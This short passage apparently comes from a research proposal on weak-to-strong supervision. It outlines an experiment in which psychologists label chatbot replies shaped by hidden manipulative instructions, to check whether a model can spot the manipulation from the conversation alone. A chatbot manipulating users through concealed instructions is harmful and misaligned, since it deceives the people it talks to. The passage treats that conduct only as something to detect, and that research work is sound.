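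Drug interactions can't substitute for manipulation, so the experiment would need a second set of chatbot replies, labeled by psychologists who can see the chatbot's hidden instructions. The student and the labeler would see only the conversation. Before training on weak labels, the researchers would have to check whether the ceiling model can recognize the manipulation from the conversation alone.
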